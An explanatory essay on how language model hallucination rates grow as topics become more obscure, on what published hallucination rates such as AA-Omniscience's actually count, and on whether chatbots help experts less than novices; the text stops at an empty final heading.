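# How language model errors grow with the depth of a topic, and how useful the models remain to experts

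## The claim that chatbots help experts less

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. These models sometimes hallucinate, which means that they present a false or unsupported statement as fact. They tend to do this more on specialised or thinly documented subjects than on subjects that many sources cover. Many people conclude from this pattern, and from everyday experience, that the more someone knows about a subject, the less a chatbot helps.

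The idea is about as old as chatbots. When they were new, an article in Prospect advised anyone who wanted to see a language model hallucinate to ask it about a subject they knew. Nielsen's *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* connects AI with the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, Michael Crichton's name for the way newspaper readers find a story about their own field full of mistakes but trust the next story anyway. The comparison makes experts' experience weaker evidence that chatbots do worse on their subjects, because chatbots may make just as many mistakes on other subjects that the same people don't notice.

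Suppose someone asks a chatbot three questions about penicillin: who discovered it, which bacterial enzymes it blocks, and how many hours one laboratory incubated its cultures in a particular experiment. Thousands of books and web pages record that Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, and any pharmacology textbook explains that it blocks the enzymes that cross-link the cell wall. The incubation time appears only in a 1974 paper with a dozen citations. Say the chatbot answers all three questions in the same tone but gets the incubation time wrong. A novice learns something from the first two answers and can't tell that the third is wrong. A microbiologist already knew the first two and only needed to ask the third. If the number looks odd, the microbiologist will look up the paper, and the chatbot will have saved no time. A correct answer might have saved an afternoon.

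### Where the answers come from

During training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text and has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word). The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token slightly more likely. A model can predict the word after "penicillin was discovered by Alexander" only if its parameters somehow encode the association, though they contain no readable list of facts. When a fact recurs in thousands of documents, training adjusts the parameters in the same direction thousands of times. A figure from a single paper leads to only one or two such adjustments, which later training may undo. Very many facts appear this rarely, and researchers call them the long tail.

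A chatbot without search or documents relies on recall from its parameters. When that recall is weak, next-word prediction still produces a fluent sentence with a plausible number in it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, attributes hallucinations largely to this mechanism and expects them to persist as long as next-word prediction remains at the core of the models. Developers can train a model to abstain, which means declining a question or saying that it does not know.

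Many models can now write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, and base their answer on them. This helps when the answer follows from what the model learned in training, as in a calculation or a proof, but it can't supply a fact that the model didn't learn in training, such as an incubation time. Web search can supply it if the paper that reports it is online and the search finds it, because the software adds the retrieved text to the model's input. Search can also introduce errors. Shao describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers.

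### What "deep" means

People call a question deep for at least three different reasons, and the reasons come apart.

A question can be hard because few sources mention its subject. The birthplace of a forgotten poet is an obscure fact, though a child could understand the question. A question can also be hard because it turns on a fine detail, even when the subject is famous. Communications of the ACM gives an example in which an early version of ChatGPT was given a question that described spacetime as a Riemannian manifold, and explained why this was so. Physicists model spacetime as a Lorentzian manifold. Relativity is well known, but the mistake is in one technical word, and most readers would miss it. Finally, a question can require difficult reasoning. A new problem about prime numbers may need only facts from a first-year textbook, and still be too hard for nearly everyone.

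The kind of depth matters because thinking helps mostly with difficult reasoning, while search helps mostly with obscurity and detail. A finding about one kind need not carry over to another. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), for instance, tests an extreme form of obscurity, and its results don't show how well a model reasons. Jung and Gonen invented more than 60,000 plausible terms and names as a stand-in for rare ones, and asked six small open models released in 2024 and 2025 about them. The models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. So even at maximum obscurity, the wording of the question roughly doubled the errors. The models also differed widely, from 7.3% to 73.3%.

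"Expert" needs the same care, because domain expertise, or knowledge of the subject, is different from skill with the tool, which includes knowing what to put in a prompt, when to switch on search and when to start again. In a March report on the use of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often, and about 3 points more often within the same narrow kind of task. Claude itself judged what counted as success. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, and people who got little out of Claude had probably left, as the report acknowledges. Still, such a gap could easily be mistaken for an effect of domain expertise, since experts in technical fields were often early users.

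Research on expertise does not always separate knowledge of a subject from experience with AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) measured data-science expertise with 28 survey items, seven of which concern how often a person does such work with AI. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) observes that earlier studies of programmers mostly relied on self-reported programming experience and did not analyse different types of experience.

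### The argument

Spelled out, the everyday claim seems to rest on four premises:

1. A model's errors rise with the depth of the question.
2. Experts ask deeper questions than novices do.
3. Experts notice more of the errors, and pay for it in time spent checking.
4. Experts already know much of what the model gets right.

The conclusion is that a model's marginal usefulness (how much better or faster a person works with it than without it) falls as the person's domain expertise grows.

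The claim that errors tend to rise with depth is plausible, but any particular figure dates quickly. *Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education*, a study of answers to radiology questions, found that general questions drew the largest share of very good or excellent answers and specific medical questions the smallest. GPT-3.5 had the lowest shares, with 35.8% on general questions and 17% on specific ones, and GPT-4o had the highest, with 77.8% and 53.4%. GPT-4o, itself now an old model, did better on the specific questions than GPT-3.5 had done on the general ones.

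The claims that experts ask deeper questions and that they already know the answers are in some tension. Microbiologists who ask only about obscure incubation times are asking for things microbiologists don't already know, whereas an answer about cell walls would probably be correct and probably tell them nothing new. Question depth and prior knowledge can each reduce how much a chatbot helps an expert, but largely on different questions, so the two effects should not both be counted in full for the same question.

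Prior knowledge also matters less when the user wants work done rather than information. A doctor who could translate an abstract unaided still saves time by having a chatbot do it. An expert who catches an error spends minutes fixing it, but a novice who misses it carries a wrong answer into the next piece of work and may feel well served. The third premise therefore bears more directly on how useful a chatbot feels to an expert than on how useful it is.

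Ma and colleagues observed something like this among 20 professionals at a technology company, who had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The dataset did not record who had left. Without direction, the agent tended to make up the missing column from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the model's accuracy was high but meaningless. Two experts and no novices recognised this circularity in their own model. On average, the experts scored higher on understanding what they had built (51% against 22%), although three of the eight scored zero, and those who scored low had left most of the work to the agent. The novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete. With so few participants, these results are only suggestive, and because everyone had the agent for the main task, the study can't show who gained more from using it.

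### Do experts ask deeper questions?

This is the premise that people are most likely to grant without evidence, and the direct evidence for it is thin.

The largest study that sorts users by expertise can't settle whether chatbots help experts less. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the user's expertise in 25,033 Bing Copilot conversations from June 2024. The model labelled 63.9% of users novices and 1.6% experts. But it had only the users' messages to judge from, and its instructions described novices as people who may ask vague or general questions and experts as people who use specialised terms. Experts in this dataset ask more specialised questions because the model used those questions to identify them.

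A better test needs a measure of expertise that does not come from the question. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, asked 40 students to rate their own expertise for each of 1,270 queries in chemistry, computer science and business. One self-rated expert typed "Tell me everything that you know about" two methods of scheduling computer processes. A self-rated beginner asked for a detailed account of how something correlates with spectroscopic properties, such as infrared and Raman activity. A language model that saw only the wording classified the expert as a novice. These two cases are hand-picked, and across the whole dataset wording did help to predict the ratings, at least when the model also had ten earlier queries and ratings from the same student. The students' ratings also varied within a single subject, depending on the subtopic and how recently they had encountered it. Expertise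 in this sense depends on both the person and the question, and averaging it over a whole field hides much of that variation.

*RecQuest* (2025) probably comes closest to supporting the premise. In conversations with a system that recommends products, people who knew more about the product type mentioned an average of 9.01 specific attributes, against 6.80 for novices, while novices asked more clarifying questions. This difference in detail may not extend from shopping to questions about a subject like microbiology.

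*Physician Use of Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classified 106,942 queries that 989 physicians, mostly in China, sent between August 2023 and April 2024. Only 12% concerned clinical practice. About 60% concerned medical research, and most of those were requests for writing and editing, translation, or help with data analysis and software. Clinical questions made up 14.6% of queries from physicians aged 25 or under and 10.3% from those over 40, while research queries made up 58.0% and 66.4%. The paper suggests that senior physicians rely on their own judgement in the clinic and look for outside help with research. That would fit the idea that experts don't ask what they already know, but the queries reveal little about depth, since translating an abstract is not a deep question in any of the three senses. Age is also a rough proxy for expertise. Once the researchers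 controlled for gender, department and device, the effect of age on the clinical share rounded to zero at three decimal places, although it remained statistically significant.

Specialists' questions about their own specialty seem to vary in difficulty. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* used 50 questions drawn at random from those submitted by 16 radiation oncology physicians. Of these, 15 were classed as easy, 22 as intermediate and 13 as difficult. The evaluation had no novice group for comparison, and physicians who know they are writing test questions may not ask what they would ask at work.

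Professionals often ask chatbots about things outside their own field. For the OpenAI report *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) sorted more than 800,000 work messages from American ChatGPT users in eight groups of occupations. Generic work such as writing emails made up 61.5%, tasks from the user's own occupation 21.8%, and tasks from someone else's 16.8%. Among people in legal jobs, 56% of the occupation-specific messages involved tasks from another occupation. A lawyer who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula is quite possibly a novice at spreadsheets.

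What people ask also depends on what the tool can do. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, found that queries to the search company Perplexity's agent crossed occupational boundaries and called for higher-order thinking more often than queries to its search tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) tracks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In December 2025, 35.4% of its active individual users sent at least one request that a language model estimated would have taken an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026 the figure was 70.2%. Better tools, growing skill with them and a changing mix of users are all likelier explanations than a doubling of domain expertise in five months, and any of them could make a group of users look more expert than it is.

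### Three different conclusions

"Chatbots help less the more you know" can mean that experts gain less than novices, that one person gains less on deeper questions, or that one person gains less as they learn. People often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another.

A study comparing experts with novices can give everyone the same task or let people bring their own questions. If everyone does the same task, differences in what they choose to ask drop out, and only the other three premises could explain a difference in how much AI helps them. If people bring their own questions, the effect of expertise is mixed with the effect of the question. The results so far conflict. Ma and colleagues sort earlier studies by whether AI helped the less experienced most (a leveler), helped experts most (an amplifier), or slowed experts down or gave them more to review (an inhibitor).

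Satisfaction doesn't measure how much users gain, and findings on how it varies with expertise are inconsistent. In the Copilot conversations, Palta and colleagues found that satisfaction fell when the user seemed more expert than the model's replies, mainly on complex tasks. A language model estimated both the satisfaction and the expertise. When Park and colleagues had 16 of their students rate ordinary answers from GPT-5.3 directly, the average rating barely changed with expertise, from 3.60 out of 5 for self-rated novices to 3.52 for self-rated experts, though only 25 of the 522 ratings came from experts.

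A higher error rate on deeper questions does not by itself mean that chatbots help less with them. The *Anthropic Economic Index* (January 2026) found that Claude sped up more complex tasks the most, by a factor of 12 for tasks at college level and 9 for tasks at high-school level. In the same data, as The Decoder reported, success rates fell as the work grew more complex. The speed-up can still be larger because a hard task takes a person longer, so the model can save more time when it succeeds. These figures come from Claude's own analysis of conversations, and they compare tasks across many users, so they don't show what happens when one person moves from an easy question to a hard one.

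Testing the claim about learning would require studies that follow the same people for months or years, measuring what they know and how well they perform with and without the model. Comparing today's students with today's professors is a poor substitute because the two groups differ in much besides knowledge. A study that followed people through four years of training in microbiology would also have to account for changes in the chatbot over that time.

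## What a hallucination rate counts

Testing whether errors rise with depth requires a measure of error, and published hallucination rates differ widely. In its own tests, OpenAI found a rate of 1.1% for GPT-5, its main model of August 2025, on one set of questions. Three months later, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found a rate of 81% on another set. Both figures are for the version that reasons before it answers, without web search. The second test has produced even higher rates, such as the 91% that TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported for a Google model of the same period.

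The two figures for GPT-5 could both be correct, because the tests use very different questions and divide the number of mistakes by different quantities.

### The choice of denominator

Take a test with short answers. A grader marks each answer correct, partially correct or incorrect, or records that the model abstained. Call the four counts c, p, i and a. Two common rates share a numerator:

- share of wrong answers = i / (c + p + i + a)
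- conditional hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The share of wrong answers is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions. The conditional rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong, and declines 2. Its share of wrong answers is 8%, but its conditional rate is 80%, because it answered wrongly on 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. Another model gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and declines 60. Its share of wrong answers is 20% and its conditional rate is 25%. It made two and a half times as many mistakes as the first model, yet by the conditional rate it looks about three times as reliable. The conditional rate describes what a model does when it lacks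 the answer. How often it lacks the answer is a separate matter, and for that a reader needs the accuracy as well. (With the invented terms that Jung and Gonen used, the two rates coincide, since no answer can be right and a model can only make something up or abstain.)

Someone who already has an answer from a model needs another rate, the share of the answers given that are wrong. The first model gave 98 answers, of which 8 were wrong, and the other gave 40, of which 20 were wrong.

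A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so researchers can report its errors in two ways. The rate per claim is the number of false claims divided by all the claims in all the answers. The rate per response is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim, and it is usually much higher. If every claim had an independent 1.1% chance of being false, an answer with 40 claims would have a 36% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.989⁴⁰). Real mistakes probably cluster in some answers, which would lower that figure, but the rate per response is still likely to be far above 1.1%.

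OpenAI's low figures come from long-answer tests of this kind. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts and objects from many subjects, and FActScore asks for biographies. Both were designed to have graders split each answer into separate claims and check them one at a time. GPT-5's reasoning version had a rate of 1.1% on the LongFact concepts, 1.4% on the objects and 3.7% on the biographies. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 had rates of 5.9%, 7.9% and 24.2% on the same three sets. So even one model's rate could differ about fourfold depending on the questions.

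In a long answer, the model can also choose which claims to make. If asked to explain photosynthesis, it can fill a page with statements found in any textbook and leave out whatever its training covered thinly. It has no such choice when asked for a particular date, and this alone would make hallucination rates higher on short, specific questions.

### AA-Omniscience

The 81% comes from AA-Omniscience, a test published in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from all the main developers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The questions are short and specific, and each has one answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. Another asks which version of NumPy,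 a Python library, first accepted an empty list for a particular argument of a particular function.

The models get no documents or tools, so the test measures recall from parameters. The instructions tell them to give only the answer, and to say if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Few people give a chatbot this warning, and without it the models might well guess more.

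What Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate is the conditional rate, i / (p + i + a). They combine right and wrong answers in an index:

index = 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero.

GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%. That 81% is its hallucination rate, and it means that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the questions wrong (0.81 × 61). Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, got only 16% right. Its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions wrong (0.26 × 84). GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times Haiku's, but its share of wrong answers was only a little over twice Haiku's.

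The table shows the same calculation for two more models. The 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that announced the test. The last three columns are calculated from the rounded figures in the first two, so they may be off by a point or so.

| Model | Correct | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers marked right or wrong | Index |
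|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |

Of the answers they gave, Haiku and GPT-5 got about the same share wrong. Haiku's hallucination rate was low because it declined to answer more than half of the questions. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers.

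Haiku still scores higher on the index because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty is harsh. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead. GPT-5 would then lead, with a score of about 14 to Haiku's score of about 5. The two models would tie if each wrong answer deducted about 0.83 points. Whether the appropriate penalty is higher or lower than that depends on who gets the answer and whether they check it.

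Press reports have misstated the denominator of the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, defined the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those figures can't be shares of the same total. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so about 40% of all its answers were wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* defined the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which taken literally would always be 100%. The article rightly added that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance, but it also attributed GPT-5's 81% rate to GPT-5.1.

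A conditional rate can hide an improvement. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, the same as that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on FACTS, its own set of factuality tests, Google DeepMind (2025) found that the newer model's error rate was 35% lower in the part that tests recall from parameters. Both results can be true, because if a model learns more facts but still guesses just as readily when it lacks one, its share of wrong answers falls while its conditional rate stays the same.

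### Scores in 2026

The best accuracy on the original 6,000 questions rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% by the following spring, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was 72.6%, not far below GPT-5's. But that rate applied to only about a third of the questions, so the model answered about 24% of all questions wrongly, half of GPT-5's share. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had 65.4% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Between the two versions, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8% of the questions, mostly replacing abstentions, and the index didn't change. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well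 below Fable 5*. This raised its hallucination rate by 14 points over Opus 4.8's, to 50%. Its score still rose by 7 points, so its accuracy must have risen enough to outweigh the extra guesses.

At the other extreme, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's last standings for the original questions, at 1%. A model that small can hold very few specialised facts, so it must have declined to answer almost every question. Rates on the same test, calculated with the same formula, have therefore ranged from 1% to 91%, and the model with the lowest rate would be of little use to anyone with a factual question.

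In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published earlier, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. It says scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions have changed.

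Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68%, with an index (now called the net score) of 46. The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so Fable 5.1 answered about 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't get right, which is 22 out of 32, or about 69%.

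Google's models are at the other end. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It is not among the top three for net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%, and it must have left about half or more of the questions without a full answer. Its share of wrong answers would be between 2% and 4%.

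Of the answers that the grader marked right or wrong, about 24% of Fable 5.1's and about 7% of Carbon's were wrong. In late 2025, the four models in the table got between 46% and 58% of such answers wrong, on questions that were generally easier. Some of the most quoted hallucination figures come from that earlier generation, and they greatly overstate how often a leading model's definite answers are now wrong, even on questions as specialised as these.

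Fable's scores also include some answers from another Claude model, because Anthropic redirects requests that its safety systems flag. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole set of tests, mostly with scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Users get the same substitution, so the scores fairly represent the product, but they are a less exact measure of the model's own recall.

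### Questions chosen to be hard

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions so difficult that only an expert in the field would know the answer. They tested candidate questions on models from many leading laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. The announcement that all but three models were "more likely to hallucinate than give a correct answer" therefore applies to difficult questions. On an ordinary mix of questions, most of which resemble the one about who discovered penicillin, the models would give a far smaller share of wrong answers.

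Filtering of this kind can also be unfair to the models used as filters. It keeps questions that those models happened to get wrong, so they may do worse on the final set than on equally obscure questions not used in the selection. Later models don't have this handicap, which could explain some of their apparent progress, but it is unlikely to explain much of a rise from 39% to 67%.

Version 1.1 repeated the filtering, and there will probably be more rounds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now master within months tests that were meant to stay challenging for years. If a test's makers keep removing the questions that models have learned to answer, models will continue to make many mistakes on it even as they improve, so trends are only visible within one version.

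A question that only an expert could answer may also be one that most experts couldn't. An Arkansas property lawyer has no particular reason to remember which county a farm was in, and a programmer who needs to know when NumPy changed a function will look at the release notes. Jackson and colleagues report no scores for human specialists, so it is unclear how a lawyer or a programmer would do under the same conditions, without looking anything up. My guess would be badly outside a narrow specialty, but

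 the paper offers nothing to check that against.

Most of these questions are deep because they are obscure or depend on a fine detail, and few require difficult reasoning. All of them are meant to be hard, and the test has no easy questions on the same subjects for comparison, so it can't show by itself that errors rise with depth.

The leading model varied by field in the 2025 results. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in the sciences and sixteenth overall. An engineer who chose a model by its overall index could easily have passed over one that did better on engineering questions.

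### Questions and grades from models

GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the original questions from authoritative sources, and people only reviewed and validated them. Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording might favour GPT-5 family models. GPT-5's own index of −10 does not suggest favouritism, but nobody knows how it would have scored on questions written by another model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. The team chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternative models did. Its instructions count "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is NumPy version "1.5.0", though most programmers wouldn't call that a hallucination. If a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, the answer counts as an abstention, even if one of the names is right. A partial answer counts in the denominator of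 the hallucination rate but not the numerator, so a model can lower its rate by being vague.

Version 1.1 uses a newer grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. Changing the grader doesn't necessarily affect scores much. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched checks in its Intelligence Index to a newer model that August, most models' overall scores shifted by less than a point. But the index averages several tests, so a larger shift in one test could have little effect on the overall score.

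Errors in the reference answers matter more now than they did in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the reference answers are wrong and that a model answers all of those questions correctly. The grader would count each correct answer as a mistake. These would make up 2 of the 22 percentage points of wrong answers for Fable 5.1, and 2 of about 5 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would use the same faulty reference answers.

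### Benchmarks built without experts

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that people without expertise in a subject can't build a good test of it, and that bringing in experts at the end to check the results is too late. Their evidence is a small experiment they ran that went wrong.

Researchers put 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model. A political consultant and a physician answered the same questions, and the researchers treated their answers as the truth. Software then scored every answer on 12 measures, such as the density of factual claims and the frequency of references to evidence.

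On the political questions, the model scored as more prone to hallucination than the consultant, with a total of 11.0 against 9.2. On the medical questions, the physician scored considerably worse than the model. The physician's answers scored 14.9 for density of factual claims and zero for references to evidence, while the model's scored 5.0 and 1.8. The physician explained that doctors don't cite sources when they talk to patients, and answered "med school" when pressed to name one.

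The experiment shows that a plausible hallucination score can measure the style of an answer instead of its truth. It is weaker evidence about when to involve experts. The consultant helped write the political questions, while the researchers wrote the medical ones and asked the physician only for answers. But the two cases also differ in subject and in how the professionals talk, and each had only one expert. A measure that rewards citations would probably have penalised the physician no matter who wrote the questions.

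AA-Omniscience avoids this failure because its grader compares a short answer with a reference answer and ignores style. The argument applies more to its choice of questions. GPT-5 picked facts from authoritative documents, while a specialist might have picked facts that people in the field get wrong, or that they need and can't easily look up. It is unknown how different the error rates would be with a specialist's questions. They could even be lower, since facts that practitioners use every day tend to appear in more documents than the location of a farm in a 1963 lawsuit.

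## How accuracy falls as a topic is less documented

To measure how accuracy changes with depth, researchers ask models questions of the same form about subjects that vary widely in how much has been written about them. They have done this since at least 2022, and most have found that models recall well-documented facts better than thinly documented ones. The size of the gap depends on the model and on what the researchers count as documentation.

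### Counting documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that accuracy rose strongly with the count. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) used a subject's Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often it appears in training data. Models answering from memory, without looking anything up, were reliable only on popular subjects. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) asked models about US federal court cases. The models made more mistakes about cases from the district courts, the lowest level, than about Supreme Court cases, which textbooks and newspapers cover far more.

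These studies tested models that are now several generations old. Fully open models have since made it easier to count relevant training documents directly. *NanoKnow* (2026) used nanochat, a model whose training text is known, and counted the documents that contained the answer to each question. Without any text to consult, the model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in 51 or more documents as when it appeared in one to five. Accuracy also rose with the count when the model was given supporting text, so stronger recall may not fully explain the pattern.

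Accuracy also depends on the name a question uses for its subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often the training text of Pythia-12B, another open model, mentioned each subject under any name, and how often it used the name in the question. Accuracy rose with both counts, but more strongly with the count for the subject. A model may therefore do worse on a familiar subject when the user calls it by an unusual name.

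*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail persistently on rare and specialised knowledge. The reason for these failures may have changed, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

### References on 24 topics

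Few studies have measured the effects of model size and how well a topic is documented together. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics were in six groups of four, each running from broad to narrow. The education group, for example, was education, girls' education, school dropout, and the prevention of school dropout in rural areas. OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly works, listed 5.9 million works for education and 32 for dropout prevention in rural areas. The prompt asked for a list without commentary, so a model that could produce only three suitable papers could not state this without breaking the instructions. The models returned 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested.

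The SourceVerify software compared the details of each reference with those of real publications. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each had a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal or publisher 0.15 each. A matching detail counted as 1, one it could neither confirm nor refute as 0, and a contradicted one as −1. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal and no identifier has an authenticity score of (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.6. The researchers then multiplied this score by a relevance score of 1, 0.5 or 0, which another language model assigned. A final quality score of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean that 35% of the references were real.

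Four co-authors checked 288 of the references by hand, without Smith, who co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. Their verdicts matched the software's in 94.4% of ratings. All 17 disagreements involved real papers that the software couldn't confirm, and each of those references had at least one wrong detail. The software never classified a fabricated reference as real.

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

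quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works that OpenAlex lists on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't state the unit of P, but it must be billions. If P were the plain number of parameters, the formula would give even the smallest model more than 0.99 on every topic, but that model averaged 0.08.

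Climate change is the topic of about 1.2 million works. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the sum inside the brackets is then 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, which gives a score of σ(1.47) = 0.81. For rural dropout prevention, the middle term falls to 0.69 and the score to 0.35. The table gives the formula's predictions for three model sizes.

| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
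|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Model size has a larger effect than documentation in this formula. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 to the sum, while a tenfold increase in published works adds 0.46. A model ten times larger could therefore do equally well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many works. The effect of documentation also depends on the model's score. Ten times as many works add about 0.11 to a score near 0.5, but only about 0.04 to one near 0.9. Very weak models do badly on nearly every topic, and the scores of very strong models should fall only slightly as topics become less documented.

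The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.60). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds another 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size, which the formula treats as identical. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05. Even within one family, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 averaged 0.61 and 0.45. Switching between two models of the same size could therefore change the score more than moving from a well-documented topic to a fairly obscure one.

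### Why size and frequency might combine this way

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with a rough account of how a network stores facts, in which each fact is a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. There are more facts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and recalling one fact picks up interference from others. With N usable dimensions, the typical overlap between two directions is about 1/√N. The model can recall a fact if the fact's signal, which grows with how often it appeared in training, is stronger than the interference. A larger model has more dimensions and less interference, so it can recall facts that appeared less often.

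If the signal grows as a power of frequency and N grows as a power of model size, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is a weighted sum of log frequency and log size, like the one inside the formula. Smith and colleagues don't claim to have derived the S-shaped curve from this account. They also couldn't test its assumptions separately, because they had no access to the models' training data.

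Experiments with controlled datasets also support the idea that a model's space for facts is limited. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 2 gigabytes of facts, and one with 405 billion can store about 100 gigabytes.

The references also fit this account. The larger model recalled less-cited work: the real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, while the median for the 405-billion-parameter version was 806. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, produced only 22 verifiable references out of 215. Eight of its nine references in political science were to the same 1971 book, *Polyarchy*, with a different year each time.

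These citation counts matter because the number of works on a topic is an ambiguous measure. A model asked for ten papers on climate change can pick famous ones from more than a million works, but for rural dropout prevention it has to find ten suitable papers among a few dozen. It would have less choice on the narrow topic even if it remembered every paper equally well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes how often a topic's facts recur with how many facts there are. To separate the two, researchers would have to train models on texts in which the frequency of each fact is deliberately varied.

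### How far the curve stretches

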